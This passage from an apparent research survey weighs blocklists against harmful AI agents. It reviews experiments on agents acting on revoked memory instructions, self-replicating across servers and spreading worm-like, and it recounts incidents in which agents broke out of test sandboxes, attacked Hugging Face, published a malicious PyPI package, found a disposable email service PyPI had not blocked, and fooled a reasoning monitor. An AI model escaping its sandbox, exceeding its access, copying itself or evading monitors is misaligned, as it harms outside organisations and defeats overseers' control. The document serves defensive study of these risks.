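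Some malicious packages go unnoticed for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one on PyPI that stole Amazon cloud credentials from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times in that period. Average detection times of a few hours or days leave out packages that nobody has found yet, so the true average is longer.

### Agents that vary their behaviour

Older blocklists work partly because attackers repeat themselves. The machines in a botnet usually follow the same instructions, so one good signature can catch them all. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect attacking agents to adapt at each step and write new code as they go, which would make signatures harder to find and quicker to expire. They cite LAMEHUG, a program that Russian state hackers used against Ukraine in 2025. It used a language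 model to write its attack commands during the attack instead of carrying a fixed list.

The delays measured for phishing sites may make blocklists look more effective against agents than they would be. A fake login page has to stay at one address long enough for victims to arrive, which gives a list operator about a day to act. An agent that changes its address, code and methods between targets may be finished with each version within minutes. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that attackers are already splitting their work between several models and companies, so each company sees only a harmless-looking part.

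Coverage is even harder to estimate, because agents have no equivalent of the network telescope. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend building "agent honeypots", decoy systems that would attract attacking agents and record what they do. If enough honeypots ran in enough countries, researchers could check how many of the agents caught were already on a list, much as Li and colleagues did with scanners. Honeypots would still miss agents that pick their targets carefully or recognise a decoy.

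The share of agents that are harmful is also unknown, and the base-rate table shows how much the results depend on it. The definition of "harmful" is less stable for agents than for files. A file with a given hash never changes, but an agent can follow instructions on a malicious web page for ten minutes and then go back to booking flights. Whether its entry is a false positive an hour later depends on whether the list is meant to name agents that have done harm or agents that are still dangerous.

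## Experiments on revoking and copying agents

A blocklist entry can take away an agent's access, but by then the agent may have saved harmful instructions, passed work to other agents or copied itself to another machine. In 2026 researchers tested each of these possibilities, mostly on small networks they built for the tests.

### Withdrawn instructions in an agent's memory

Before they act, many agents search a memory, which is a database of facts and instructions from earlier work. When a rule changes, the software often keeps the old rule but marks it as invalid, so that people can later check which rule applied at a given time. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether this mark stops agents from following the old rule.

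The researchers used five memory systems and nine models. In each of nine scenarios, the memory held a withdrawn instruction that permitted something harmful and a newer one that prohibited it. In one scenario, an old policy let personal data go to outside vendors and the new policy banned this. An agent received an ordinary question, searched the memory and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. They repeated this ten times for every pairing of model and scenario.

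Two of the systems, Graphiti and mem0, returned both instructions and always ranked the withdrawn one first. Agents using them took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43%. The rate ranged from 15% to 60% depending on the model, and the strongest models did not do consistently better. Agents saw only the text of each instruction, without the mark, so they had no reliable way to tell which one still applied.

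The researchers got the mem0 result after switching off the default setting that hides expired records. With it on, no agent took the unsafe action. A filter that hid withdrawn records also solved the problem in Graphiti, whereas telling agents to ignore outdated facts only reduced the overall rate to 37%.

The filter works only if the memory system has marked the old rule. When the researchers announced the change in ordinary prose and left the marking to the software, Graphiti marked the old rule in four of the nine scenarios, Zep in six, and the other three systems in none. An agent that reads an email warning about tallyfetch could therefore keep its old instruction to install version 2.4.1 alongside the warning. Blocklist entries that software can apply directly would be safer.

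Agents can also accidentally defeat the filter by writing down their decisions. Shen and colleagues gave agents imitation tools that recorded every attempt but did nothing. In 62 of 360 runs, the agent used a dangerous tool and then noted its decision. A second agent, asked an ordinary question, repeated the dangerous action in 42 of those runs. When a filter hid withdrawn records from the second agent, it still repeated the action in 13. The filter had hidden the old instruction, but the first agent's note remained in memory as a new, valid record.

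How often agents act unsafely depends heavily on how the memory handles such notes. In a longer test on Graphiti, the researchers saved unsafe decisions directly as records, then had three new agents in turn consult the memory with the filter on. The first chose the unsafe action in 72% of 356 runs and the third in 83%. Graphiti's ordinary process for storing notes kept only 43 of 358 unsafe decisions and automatically marked 21 of those as out of date. With that process and the filter on, the unsafe rate stayed between 7.5% and 12.8%.

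Asking another agent to check the decision did not help much. In a test with three agents sharing one memory, a reviewer answered its own separately worded question without seeing the first agent's proposal. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 341 of 354 runs. With the filter applied to every agent's reading, no agent chose the unsafe action in 810 runs. A list operator that requires two independent reports before listing an agent should probably not count reports from agents that share a memory as independent.

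### When a revocation is complete

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* defines a revocation as complete only once the issuer has recorded it, every gateway has confirmed it and no forbidden action has gone through for a set period afterwards. The gateways, actions and period must all be fixed in advance, so the definition gives no assurance about unregistered gateways.

The researchers tested this on 16 rented machines, including eight gateways. Two receivers took in revocation notices, and each passed them on to four gateways. In the faulty condition, the researchers cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and saved the notice, so the sender's records showed a successful delivery. The researchers then sent 225 requests that the gateways should have refused. The four cut-off gateways accepted all 112 requests they received, and each request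 changed a file or a database.

The gateways refused everything while the connection worked, and again after the researchers restored it. Thirty repetitions on each of two sets of machines gave identical results. The failure rate was about 50% because the experiment placed half the gateways behind the broken connection, so it does not measure how often such faults occur in practice.

A further test used a real agent, running on a small OpenAI model, that could change its plans as it went. It attempted ten file and database tasks, and the researchers revoked its access after its first use of a tool. In 20 runs where the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more requests, all of which failed. In 20 runs where the notice got no further than the receivers, it made 344 more requests, all of which were accepted, and these led to 145 changes to files and databases. The agent completed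 very few tasks correctly, so a more competent one might do more damage or simply finish sooner.

The researchers also compared ways of deciding whether a revocation is complete, using eight test cases of which only one was complete. Counting a revocation as complete once the receiver had saved the notice was wrong in seven cases. Waiting for every gateway to confirm was still wrong in five, because some harmful actions had already gone through or nobody had checked for them. The full definition was right in all eight, but the researchers had designed both the definition and the cases.

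The operator of an open blocklist could not apply this definition, because it doesn't know who uses the list. A mail server that looks up an address in the DNS never reports whether it then refused the message. An international operator could ask the largest cloud providers, registries and gateways to register as users and confirm each entry, and publish how many had done so. Processing the confirmations should be easy, since the researchers' software stored 1,024 of them in under four seconds on one machine. Getting companies in many countries to send honest confirmations would be much harder.

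Lost notices also need a separate remedy. In one test, the sender treated a notice as delivered once the receiver had acknowledged it, so the receiver could not collect it again. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, a fifth of which were cut off from notices, a system with an independent way to fetch missed notices let through about 0.9 outdated requests per gateway, compared with 51 for a system that checked a log at intervals. When half the gateways were cut off, the system with independent fetching exceeded the researchers' limit on the number of messages. Routine downloads of the full list would avoid some of these problems.

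### What survives a listing

Suppose tallyfetch 2.4.1 had also told accounting agents to send a copy of every invoice to an outside address, and some of them had saved this as a standing procedure. The list operator publishes its entry, the cloud provider shuts down the German agents at 11:00, and their owners restart them with the harmless version 2.4.0. Any agents that saved the instruction could go on sending invoices, because it is in their memory, not in the package.

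Other agents might also be working on tasks the affected agents gave them. None of these other agents runs tallyfetch, so the version listing does not cover them.

The reaction time can therefore understate how long the harm lasts. To help owners clean up, a blocklist entry could include the period when the harmful version was available. Owners could then find the notes that affected agents wrote and the tasks they handed on in that period, and set them aside until somebody had checked them. This would require records of which agent wrote what and when, which a memory that stores only bare facts would not have.

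### Agents that copy themselves

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues built 86 tasks to test the abilities an agent would need to copy itself and keep running. They tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat, although the models succeeded at many of the individual tasks and were improving quickly.

A year later, models could do the whole job in a simple setting. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues told agents to break into a test server and install a working copy of a model there. The Claude and GPT models run only on their companies' computers, so they installed a downloadable Qwen model instead of themselves. Some models often refused the task, and the success rates in the last column exclude runs in which they refused.

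| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
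| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The success rate rose from 6% to 81% between Claude models released nine months apart. The newest model in the table dates from March 2026 or soon after, so the best current models would probably do better. Refusals offer limited protection. The researchers found that rewording the request could get round them in the Qwen models, and anyone who downloads a model can train it not to refuse.

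In one chain of copies, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, that copy copied itself to Finland, and the next copy reached India, all in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help. Canada would have had less than an hour to add the agent to a national blocklist before the first copy was in another country.

The researchers made the task much easier than it would be on the internet. Each target had one simple weakness and no security software, and the agents knew its address. Targets also needed a powerful graphics processor, which few servers on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The Qwen3.5-122B copies were less successful than the original. They succeeded 9% of the time in the second round of copying and 6%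 in the third, though these rounds involved different targets.

Cybersecurity experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* pointed out that large models take up hundreds of gigabytes, so moving one around a monitored network would attract attention. This is a good reason to doubt that the largest models could spread unnoticed, but it is weaker for small models and on the networks of companies that move large AI files every day.

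In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI agent spread through a more varied network of 33 machines, including Windows computers, Linux servers and household devices. The agent ran on a downloadable model small enough for one graphics processor. In 15 runs of seven days each, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and some copies were seven generations removed from the original. It also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended. The researchers had put common weaknesses on every machine. They gave the agent no means of hiding, so a criminal version might be harder to find.

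More recently, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at cheap devices in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which Anthropic published in October. They found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model that is also downloadable, managed the whole process in a simplified test. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four out of five trials. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match it by the end of 2026 if those models kept improving at the same rate.

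Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software had started the agents, that the agents had been told to spread, and that the target machines required no login. As Nolan reports, he also argued that the experiment did not show what its headline suggested. His points apply more to the forecast than to the result for GLM-5.2, since nobody had yet shown a small model completing the process. All three teams had told their agents to spread, so the results concern whether agents can spread, not whether they would try to unprompted. Air and colleagues cite a report by the UK AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests up to 2025.

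### How long defenders would have

The calculation used for worms in the earlier models can also be applied to these copying speeds. The chain from Canada to India took about 54 minutes per copy. If every attempt succeeded at that speed, a list operator would have to find and block each infected machine within 54 minutes on average to keep the reproduction number below one. If one attempt in three succeeded and failed attempts took just as long, the limit would be about 2 hours and 40 minutes. At a 6% success rate, it would be about 15 hours.

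These limits are probably too strict for a real outbreak, because they assume that every copy can find another suitable target. Spread was much slower in the larger network, where the agent went from one machine to about 20 in a week. That is a little over four doublings, or one every 39 hours on average, though growth was probably faster at first and slowed as the agent ran out of targets. Zhou and Freeman expect a population on cheap devices to double every few days.

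Gateways that download a list once a day could keep up with such speeds if someone noticed the copies promptly. Air and colleagues cite a security company's 2024 figure of 10 days for the median time organisations take to detect an intrusion. A population that doubles every 39 hours would grow about 70-fold in that time if it did not run out of machines.

The copies would also be hard to blocklist, because they run on hijacked computers and need no account with an AI company. The agents in Air and colleagues' experiments set up each copy differently, so it would be hard to find one signature that matches them all. Listing the model version would also block its legitimate users, and a copy on a hijacked computer does not have to disclose which model it uses. The blocklist's operator would probably have to list machines one by one and ask their owners or cloud providers to disconnect them.

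### Unsafe behaviour passing between agents

An agent can also influence others without copying itself. Wu and colleagues describe this process using four states from models of disease. An agent is susceptible if it has seen nothing harmful, exposed once it has received another agent's unsafe plan, and infected once it acts on the plan or proposes to do so. It is recovered once it returns to safe behaviour or somebody isolates or resets it. The agent's underlying AI model does not change, so a recovered agent can become infected again.

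They tested how readily agents move from exposed to infected, using 20 invented workplace scenarios such as responding to a security incident or issuing refunds. Each agent did a legitimate task, received a direct request to do something harmful, or took over from a previous agent that was about to do the same harmful thing, with no new instruction except to continue. Each model attempted every scenario once under each condition.

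| Model | Harm on a normal task | Harm after a direct request | Harm after taking over an unsafe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The models rarely did harm on their own but often finished harmful work they had inherited. Zero in 20 attempts, though, is compatible with a true rate of almost 14%. For Qwen3.8-27B, the increase over a direct request was one scenario out of 20, which could easily be chance.

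The risk was greatest when the inherited work included a complete harmful action that was ready to carry out. The researchers also gave GLM-5.3-Flash shortened versions of the unsafe work. The model did harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the text ended with a complete action, and in none of the 38 where it broke off in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text. Removing actions that have not yet been carried out from transferred work might therefore prevent some of the harm, though nobody tested this directly.

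To work out how quickly someone would have to isolate an infected agent, Wu and colleagues give the reproduction number, for agents that all behave alike, as

R₀ = λq / γ

where λ is the rate at which an infected agent passes its plan to others, q is the probability that a recipient adopts it, and γ is the rate at which infected agents recover or are isolated. The average time that an agent stays infected is 1/γ, so the outbreak dies out if this time is shorter than 1/(λq).

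The experiment gives a rough estimate only for q. Suppose an infected agent passes its plan to four others an hour (an invented figure). Defenders would then have to isolate infected agents within about 38 minutes on average if q is 40%, and within 16 minutes if it is 95%. At one contact a day, the limits would be two and a half days and about 25 hours. The unknown contact rate matters far more than the difference between the models.

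The estimate of q counts only harmful actions that the agents completed, so it misses agents that adopted a plan but failed to carry it out. It could also be too high, because the researchers presented the unsafe work as the agent's own unfinished task, and an agent might be more suspicious of a message from a stranger. A modified Qwen model wrote all the unsafe work, and plans that arise naturally may be less persuasive.

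Agents can come into contact even where their operators expect none. Wu and colleagues examined 14 ways of running agents in tests and showed that, in one of them, two supposedly separate runs could exchange messages under the default network settings. Turning off the receiving run's network access stopped this. The researchers did not measure how often agents find and use such connections, or how quickly infected agents recover, so R₀ remains unknown for any real system.

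### No test of a shared list

None of these experiments included a blocklist shared by independent organisations. In the gateway study, one team ran the sender, the receivers and the gateways, and could make every gateway adopt a revocation once the connection worked. The copying experiments measured spread without a list operator trying to stop it. These experiments therefore did not measure the combined effect of slow detection, disputed evidence and organisations that ignore the list.

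Researchers could test much of this safely. One team has already timed browser blocklists from outside by reporting imitation phishing sites to them. Researchers could similarly send harmless agents to cooperating companies in several countries, where the agents would leave evidence of invented misconduct. The researchers would then report the agents to a trial list operator and record when each company began to refuse them. They could also report a few innocent agents to see how many were listed and how long each company took to let them back in.

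## Records of agent incidents

Several public databases collect reports of harm that AI agents have caused. These reports show which identifiers are found after an incident, who finds them and how long that takes. They cannot show how often agents cause harm, because nobody reports the runs without incidents.

### What the databases hold

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, and human editors decide which ones describe a new incident. Incidents include near misses as well as actual harm. The database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), and 1,505 by June 2026, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses AI models to sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matters. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI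 incident monitoring* (2026) counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's records. Together, these are about ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database had, probably because software can read far more news than editors can.

An OECD entry can be quite specific. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) names the model (Claude Opus 4.6) and the coding tool (Cursor), and reports a 30-hour outage at PocketOS, which runs software for rental businesses. An AI model wrote the summary. Even with the model's name, a list operator could do little, because listing Claude Opus 4.6 would cut off all its other users and no block could have arrived in the nine seconds the deletion took.

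The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection of 2,249 records, are not mainly about agents, and incidents involving agents are difficult to find in them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a search of both that found 695 such incidents. The researchers then checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 more. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the true total.

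Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to cover only incidents involving AI agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, found 602 candidates, and merged duplicates to leave 487 records. They excluded another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a supporting source. Each record has a permanent number, such as AIR-2025-0061 for the Replit database deletion. The project's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, compares these numbers to CVE numbers, which let security notices and scanners identify the same software flaw consistently. A blocklist entry could cite an incident's number as the reason for the listing.

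The registry separates real harm from demonstrations. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. Kumar and colleagues class this as a demonstration because there is no documented case of a customer losing data. Their main group is the 336 records in which a system built on generative AI took the action itself. Of these, 81 (24%) involved real harm.

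It would be wrong to conclude that agents do harm 24% of the time. The share depends on how events become public, as the figures for the whole registry show:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| An agent failed with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Somebody found a flaw and reported it responsibly | 199 | 2 |
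| Researchers staged a demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 38% involve real harm. If people had published twice as many flaws and demonstrations with the same results, that share would have fallen to about a quarter, even though agents would be no safer. In the main group the share is 24%, but it rises to 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records.

Calculating a failure rate also requires a count of everything the agents did. Suppose one company's agents complete a million tasks a day, another's complete 10,000, and each company has ten records in the registry. The second company's agents fail 100 times as often, but the two would look equal in the registry. An attack on one victim and a campaign against thousands also get one record each. Kumar and colleagues therefore rule out using the registry to rank vendors, so a list operator could not use it to decide whose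 agents to distrust. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collect.

Individual records can be wrong too. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) checked 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and confirmed 168 as recorded. Another 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model, and nine conflicted with their sources or remained unconfirmed. A wrong model name does little harm in a collection meant for learning, but on a blocklist it could cut off the wrong model's users.

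The cause of an incident is harder to establish than the names involved. The same researchers asked an AI model to relabel 72 real-world incidents without showing it their own labels. The model matched their labels in 66 cases on whether an attacker was present, but in only 55 on the root cause. A list operator needs to know the cause to decide whether to list the agent, a package it used, or nothing.

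### What a report would have to contain

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report on a compromised agent should include. Because an agent can go wrong gradually over many steps, they want a record of the whole sequence rather than a single input and output. The first column below lists the fields most relevant to a blocklist, and the second suggests what an operator could do with each.

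| Field | Possible use by a list operator |
|---|---|
| The identity under which the agent acted | List that agent, or ask the issuer to revoke its credential |
| The chain of delegation back to the person or agent that began the task | Find the owner and any other agents involved |
| Available tools with their versions, and the tools the agent used | List a harmful version |
| Data that the agent read and wrote, including its memory | Find instructions that would outlast a listing |
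| The tokens it used to log in | Tell the issuers what to cancel |
| The freedom it had by design, and the freedom it exercised | Judge whether a person approved the harmful step |
| Messages between agents | Find other agents that the harm may have reached |

In the tallyfetch example, the tool field would show version 2.4.1 on every affected machine. Each agent's record of memory writes would show whether it had saved the instruction to send invoices to an outside address.

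Today's public records fall far short of this standard. Kumar and colleagues could not establish which tools the agent had access to in any of their 487 records, and for 390 of them they found no information in the sources on whether a safeguard had worked. Even the experts' list has no separate row for the model's version, though it includes the versions of tools.

The required facts are also divided between two parties. The victim can see which network addresses, accounts and stolen tokens the agent used, and what it did on the victim's machines. The company running the agent can see the agent's model, memory, delegation chain and reasoning. Neither can complete the report alone, and at first they may not know of each other.

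Filling in every field would create other risks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company just to force it to reveal confidential information in its incident report. An agent could also alter its own logs, and a competitor could file false reports. To protect privacy, Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing free text with categories broad enough that many reports fall into each. A blocklist, however, needs an identifier that picks out one agent or file. An operator could perhaps divide each report in two, publishing the categories and sending the identifiers only to the organisations that enforce the list. The operator could also store a fingerprint of each stolen token instead of the token itself, so that the issuer could recognise the token but a thief could not use it.

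### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers and went to look for them. OpenAI has published a detailed technical report, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises it. Together with Hugging Face's own account, they give this sequence:

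- 12 May: During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal server that supplies software packages.
- 26 May: Agents use a flaw in that server to reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the notes and some forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace the activity to ExploitGym. The people on call advise that the test need not stop.
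- 4 to 7 July: The agents' heavy use knocks out the server. OpenAI takes it offline, revokes the agents' credentials and resumes its security tests.
- 8 July: Agents get back onto the internet.
- 9 July, 02:28 UTC: The agents take the first of about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).
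- 10 July: An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and shares them with the others.
- 11 and 12 July: Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours they gain administrator-level access to several groups of machines.
- 13 July, 14:14 UTC: The last reconstructed action takes place.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the break-in.
- 19 July: Another monitoring alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity.
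- 20 July: The two companies work out that they may be investigating the same incident.
- 21 July: OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible.

The agents averaged about 160 actions an hour over those four and a half days. A blocklist operator would first have heard of them in the week of 13 July, when Hugging Face detected the break-in, which was nearly over by then.

Hugging Face could not have put the attacker's model on a blocklist. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that it did not know which model the attacker was using, or even whether a company hosted it. The main model was an unreleased one that only OpenAI ran, so no outsider could have blocked it by name. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, was also involved. Blocking it would have affected paying customers, whose version had the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test.

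A blocklist of the model versions used in the attack on Hugging Face would have missed a third model. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left on OpenAI's package server, and used them to regain administrator access to it. These agents had taken no part in the attack.

Instance listings would have been almost as awkward. The agents worked from many short-lived virtual machines and moved their control channel between public services, so any listed address would soon have been out of date. Many of the accounts they used belonged to innocent people who had accidentally exposed their passwords or tokens. The agents also relayed traffic through an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company whose other customers had nothing to do with the attack. The right response in these cases was to cancel the stolen credentials,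 which Hugging Face did itself.

A shared list might have helped most by connecting the two investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face's investigation had also found OpenAI's server name and the account holding those files. None of these identifiers appeared in the 16 July announcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

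If Hugging Face had known the server name by 16 July and sent it to the operator of an international blocklist, OpenAI could have recognised the name as its own that day, three days before its own alert. Agents were still attacking OpenAI's internal network during those three days and gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. The listing could have helped OpenAI even if nobody had blocked anything.

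OpenAI had a much better chance to stop the agents on 27 June, twelve days before the first reconstructed action. It already knew which test was responsible and could have ended the test without asking anyone.

### The package that ran on 15 systems

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most relevant case, Claude Mythos 5 had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's network. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

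Claude found a document telling a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It then published a malicious package with that name on PyPI, the real public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, which leaked credentials that Claude used to get into that company's database.

Claude needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and PyPI blocks some email providers. Claude tried several ways to get money for a phone number, which it needed to register an address elsewhere, and failed. It then found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. A blocklist of email providers works only if it includes nearly all the disposable ones, because a persistent agent needs to find only one that the operator missed.

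PyPI's automatic checks removed the package. Since most people download Python code from PyPI, this achieved most of what listing the version could have. An international list could still have reached companies with their own stored copies and warned the owners of the 15 systems. That warning would have been valuable, since Claude's break-ins affected three organisations in all and neither of the two that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

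Such a listing may exist. OSV (2026), a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, has an entry for version 999.9.9 of the package anthropickit. Anthropic has not named the package in its case, but according to the security vendor Corgea, the security firm Aikido identified anthropickit as a likely match. Amazon's scanner last updated its reports on anthropickit at 07:05 UTC on 14 June, and the shared collection imported them at 07:43. If this was the same package, passing a finished report from one organisation to another took 38 minutes, a large part of the hour for which the package was available.

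The entry covers one version, but Anthropic counted three in a later assessment. An operator could reasonably blocklist a package like this by name alone, because it has no harmless versions.

The dates in the public record are misleading for measuring reaction times. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* page dates the incident to 30 July, the day Anthropic announced it. If the match with anthropickit is right, that date is at least 46 days too late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* warns that incident records generally carry the date of the report, which can be days or months after the event.

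Anthropic began its search on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July, a week after the search began. However, the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. In August it found that the search had missed a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which its software selected 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as serious.

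Roughly seven months passed between the January incident and its discovery. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, and that this may be too short for an attack that develops slowly. A company that kept those logs for only six months might have deleted the evidence before the incident was discovered.

An address list could have helped in one of the other incidents, in which an unreleased Claude model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a company's application. Some of the targets' owners could have reported the scanning address while the model was still searching. But this would have depended on the operator hearing about it, and the scanner lists that Li and colleagues studied covered less than 2% of scanners.

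### The Medicare portal and the police tip line

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

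Until September, a list operator could have learned of the breach only from OpenAI or from someone who examined the portal's records. If the portal's staff had spotted the agent, they might have been able to list its account or address, and health agencies elsewhere could then have refused it access. Three months later, an address would have been useless, and closing the hole in the portal was the most valuable step. OpenAI could have stopped the agent at any point.

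In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The tip went to spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes other unintended actions Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

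A blocklist would not have prevented the tip, because the agent sent one message through a public form and had done nothing earlier that would have justified listing it. Listing Claude Haiku 4.5 would have cut off everyone else who used it. The spam filter dealt with the message by judging its content, without needing to know who sent it. Anthropic removed the cause by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

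### Who finds out and who reports

The company that runs an agent usually has the best evidence about an incident and decides what to publish. It also controls the incident record, its labels and the timing of its release, as *Deviant Machines* (2026) points out. Companies' filings with financial regulators fill few of the gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with such filings and found 1,049 that involved a type of risk the company had not disclosed beforehand. Companies added that type of risk to later filings in only 99 of these cases (9%). Reporting can be optional even in serious cases, as Arnold and Llerena argue about the Hugging Face break-in in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

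Even a company that wants to disclose everything may not know what its agents have done. *Deviant Machines* notes that OpenAI expects its review of "petabytes of agent activity logs" to take months and has been notifying dozens of outside organisations. METR, an independent evaluation group, warns in its list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

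Outsiders have sometimes found agent activity that companies had not disclosed. Researchers at Transluce built a record of agent activity from traces on public websites, which the developer could not edit. According to *Deviant Machines*, their data moved the earliest known activity from May 2026 back to March, and possibly to November 2025. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page describes another case found by outsiders, in which agents apparently linked to OpenAI made thousands of edits to a German programming wiki and reportedly used it to coordinate with each other and get around restrictions.

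Of all these cases, the wiki probably suits a shared list best. The agents kept coming back and left thousands of public traces that the site's owner could see. The owner could have reported the accounts or addresses behind the edits, and other small wikis could have blocked them before the agents moved on to them. Wiki operators could have done this without the company's help or the name of the model. By contrast, a single break-in with a stolen password leaves almost nothing another organisation could use.

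### Stopping an agent at the source

OpenAI can now stop its own agents much faster than any shared list could. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, the agents would have taken one or two more actions in that time. A gateway that downloads its list every five minutes would usually not have the new entry by then.

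The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order, and in July nobody gave one for ten days after the attack on Hugging Face began. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule that should shorten the wait. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, OpenAI halts the process. Together, the two steps would take just under 31 minutes from the alert, or about 80 actions at the same pace. The rule would presumably have required the staff on call on 27 June to stop the test, since they had already confirmed that the activity was real.

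The rule works only if there is an alert. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its own incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour, but one that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package. Claude had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

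Stopping one job is also easier than stopping a model everywhere, and blocklists face a similar difference between listing one agent and listing a version. OpenAI began halting ExploitGym runs soon after the alert of 19 July. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work using that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found another copy of a model from the same family still running and shut that down too. The last shutdown came ten days after the alert, although OpenAI owned every machine involved and did not need anyone else's agreement.

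Halting research is expensive, so a company has a reason to hesitate. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards, which included pausing some research runs after the incident, brought "great cost and delays". An outside report with evidence could add pressure. For example, an international operator could send each new entry to the company that appears to run the agent and ask it to halt the job within 30 minutes or explain why the entry is wrong. For agents on hosted models, that might achieve more than sending the entry to thousands of websites.

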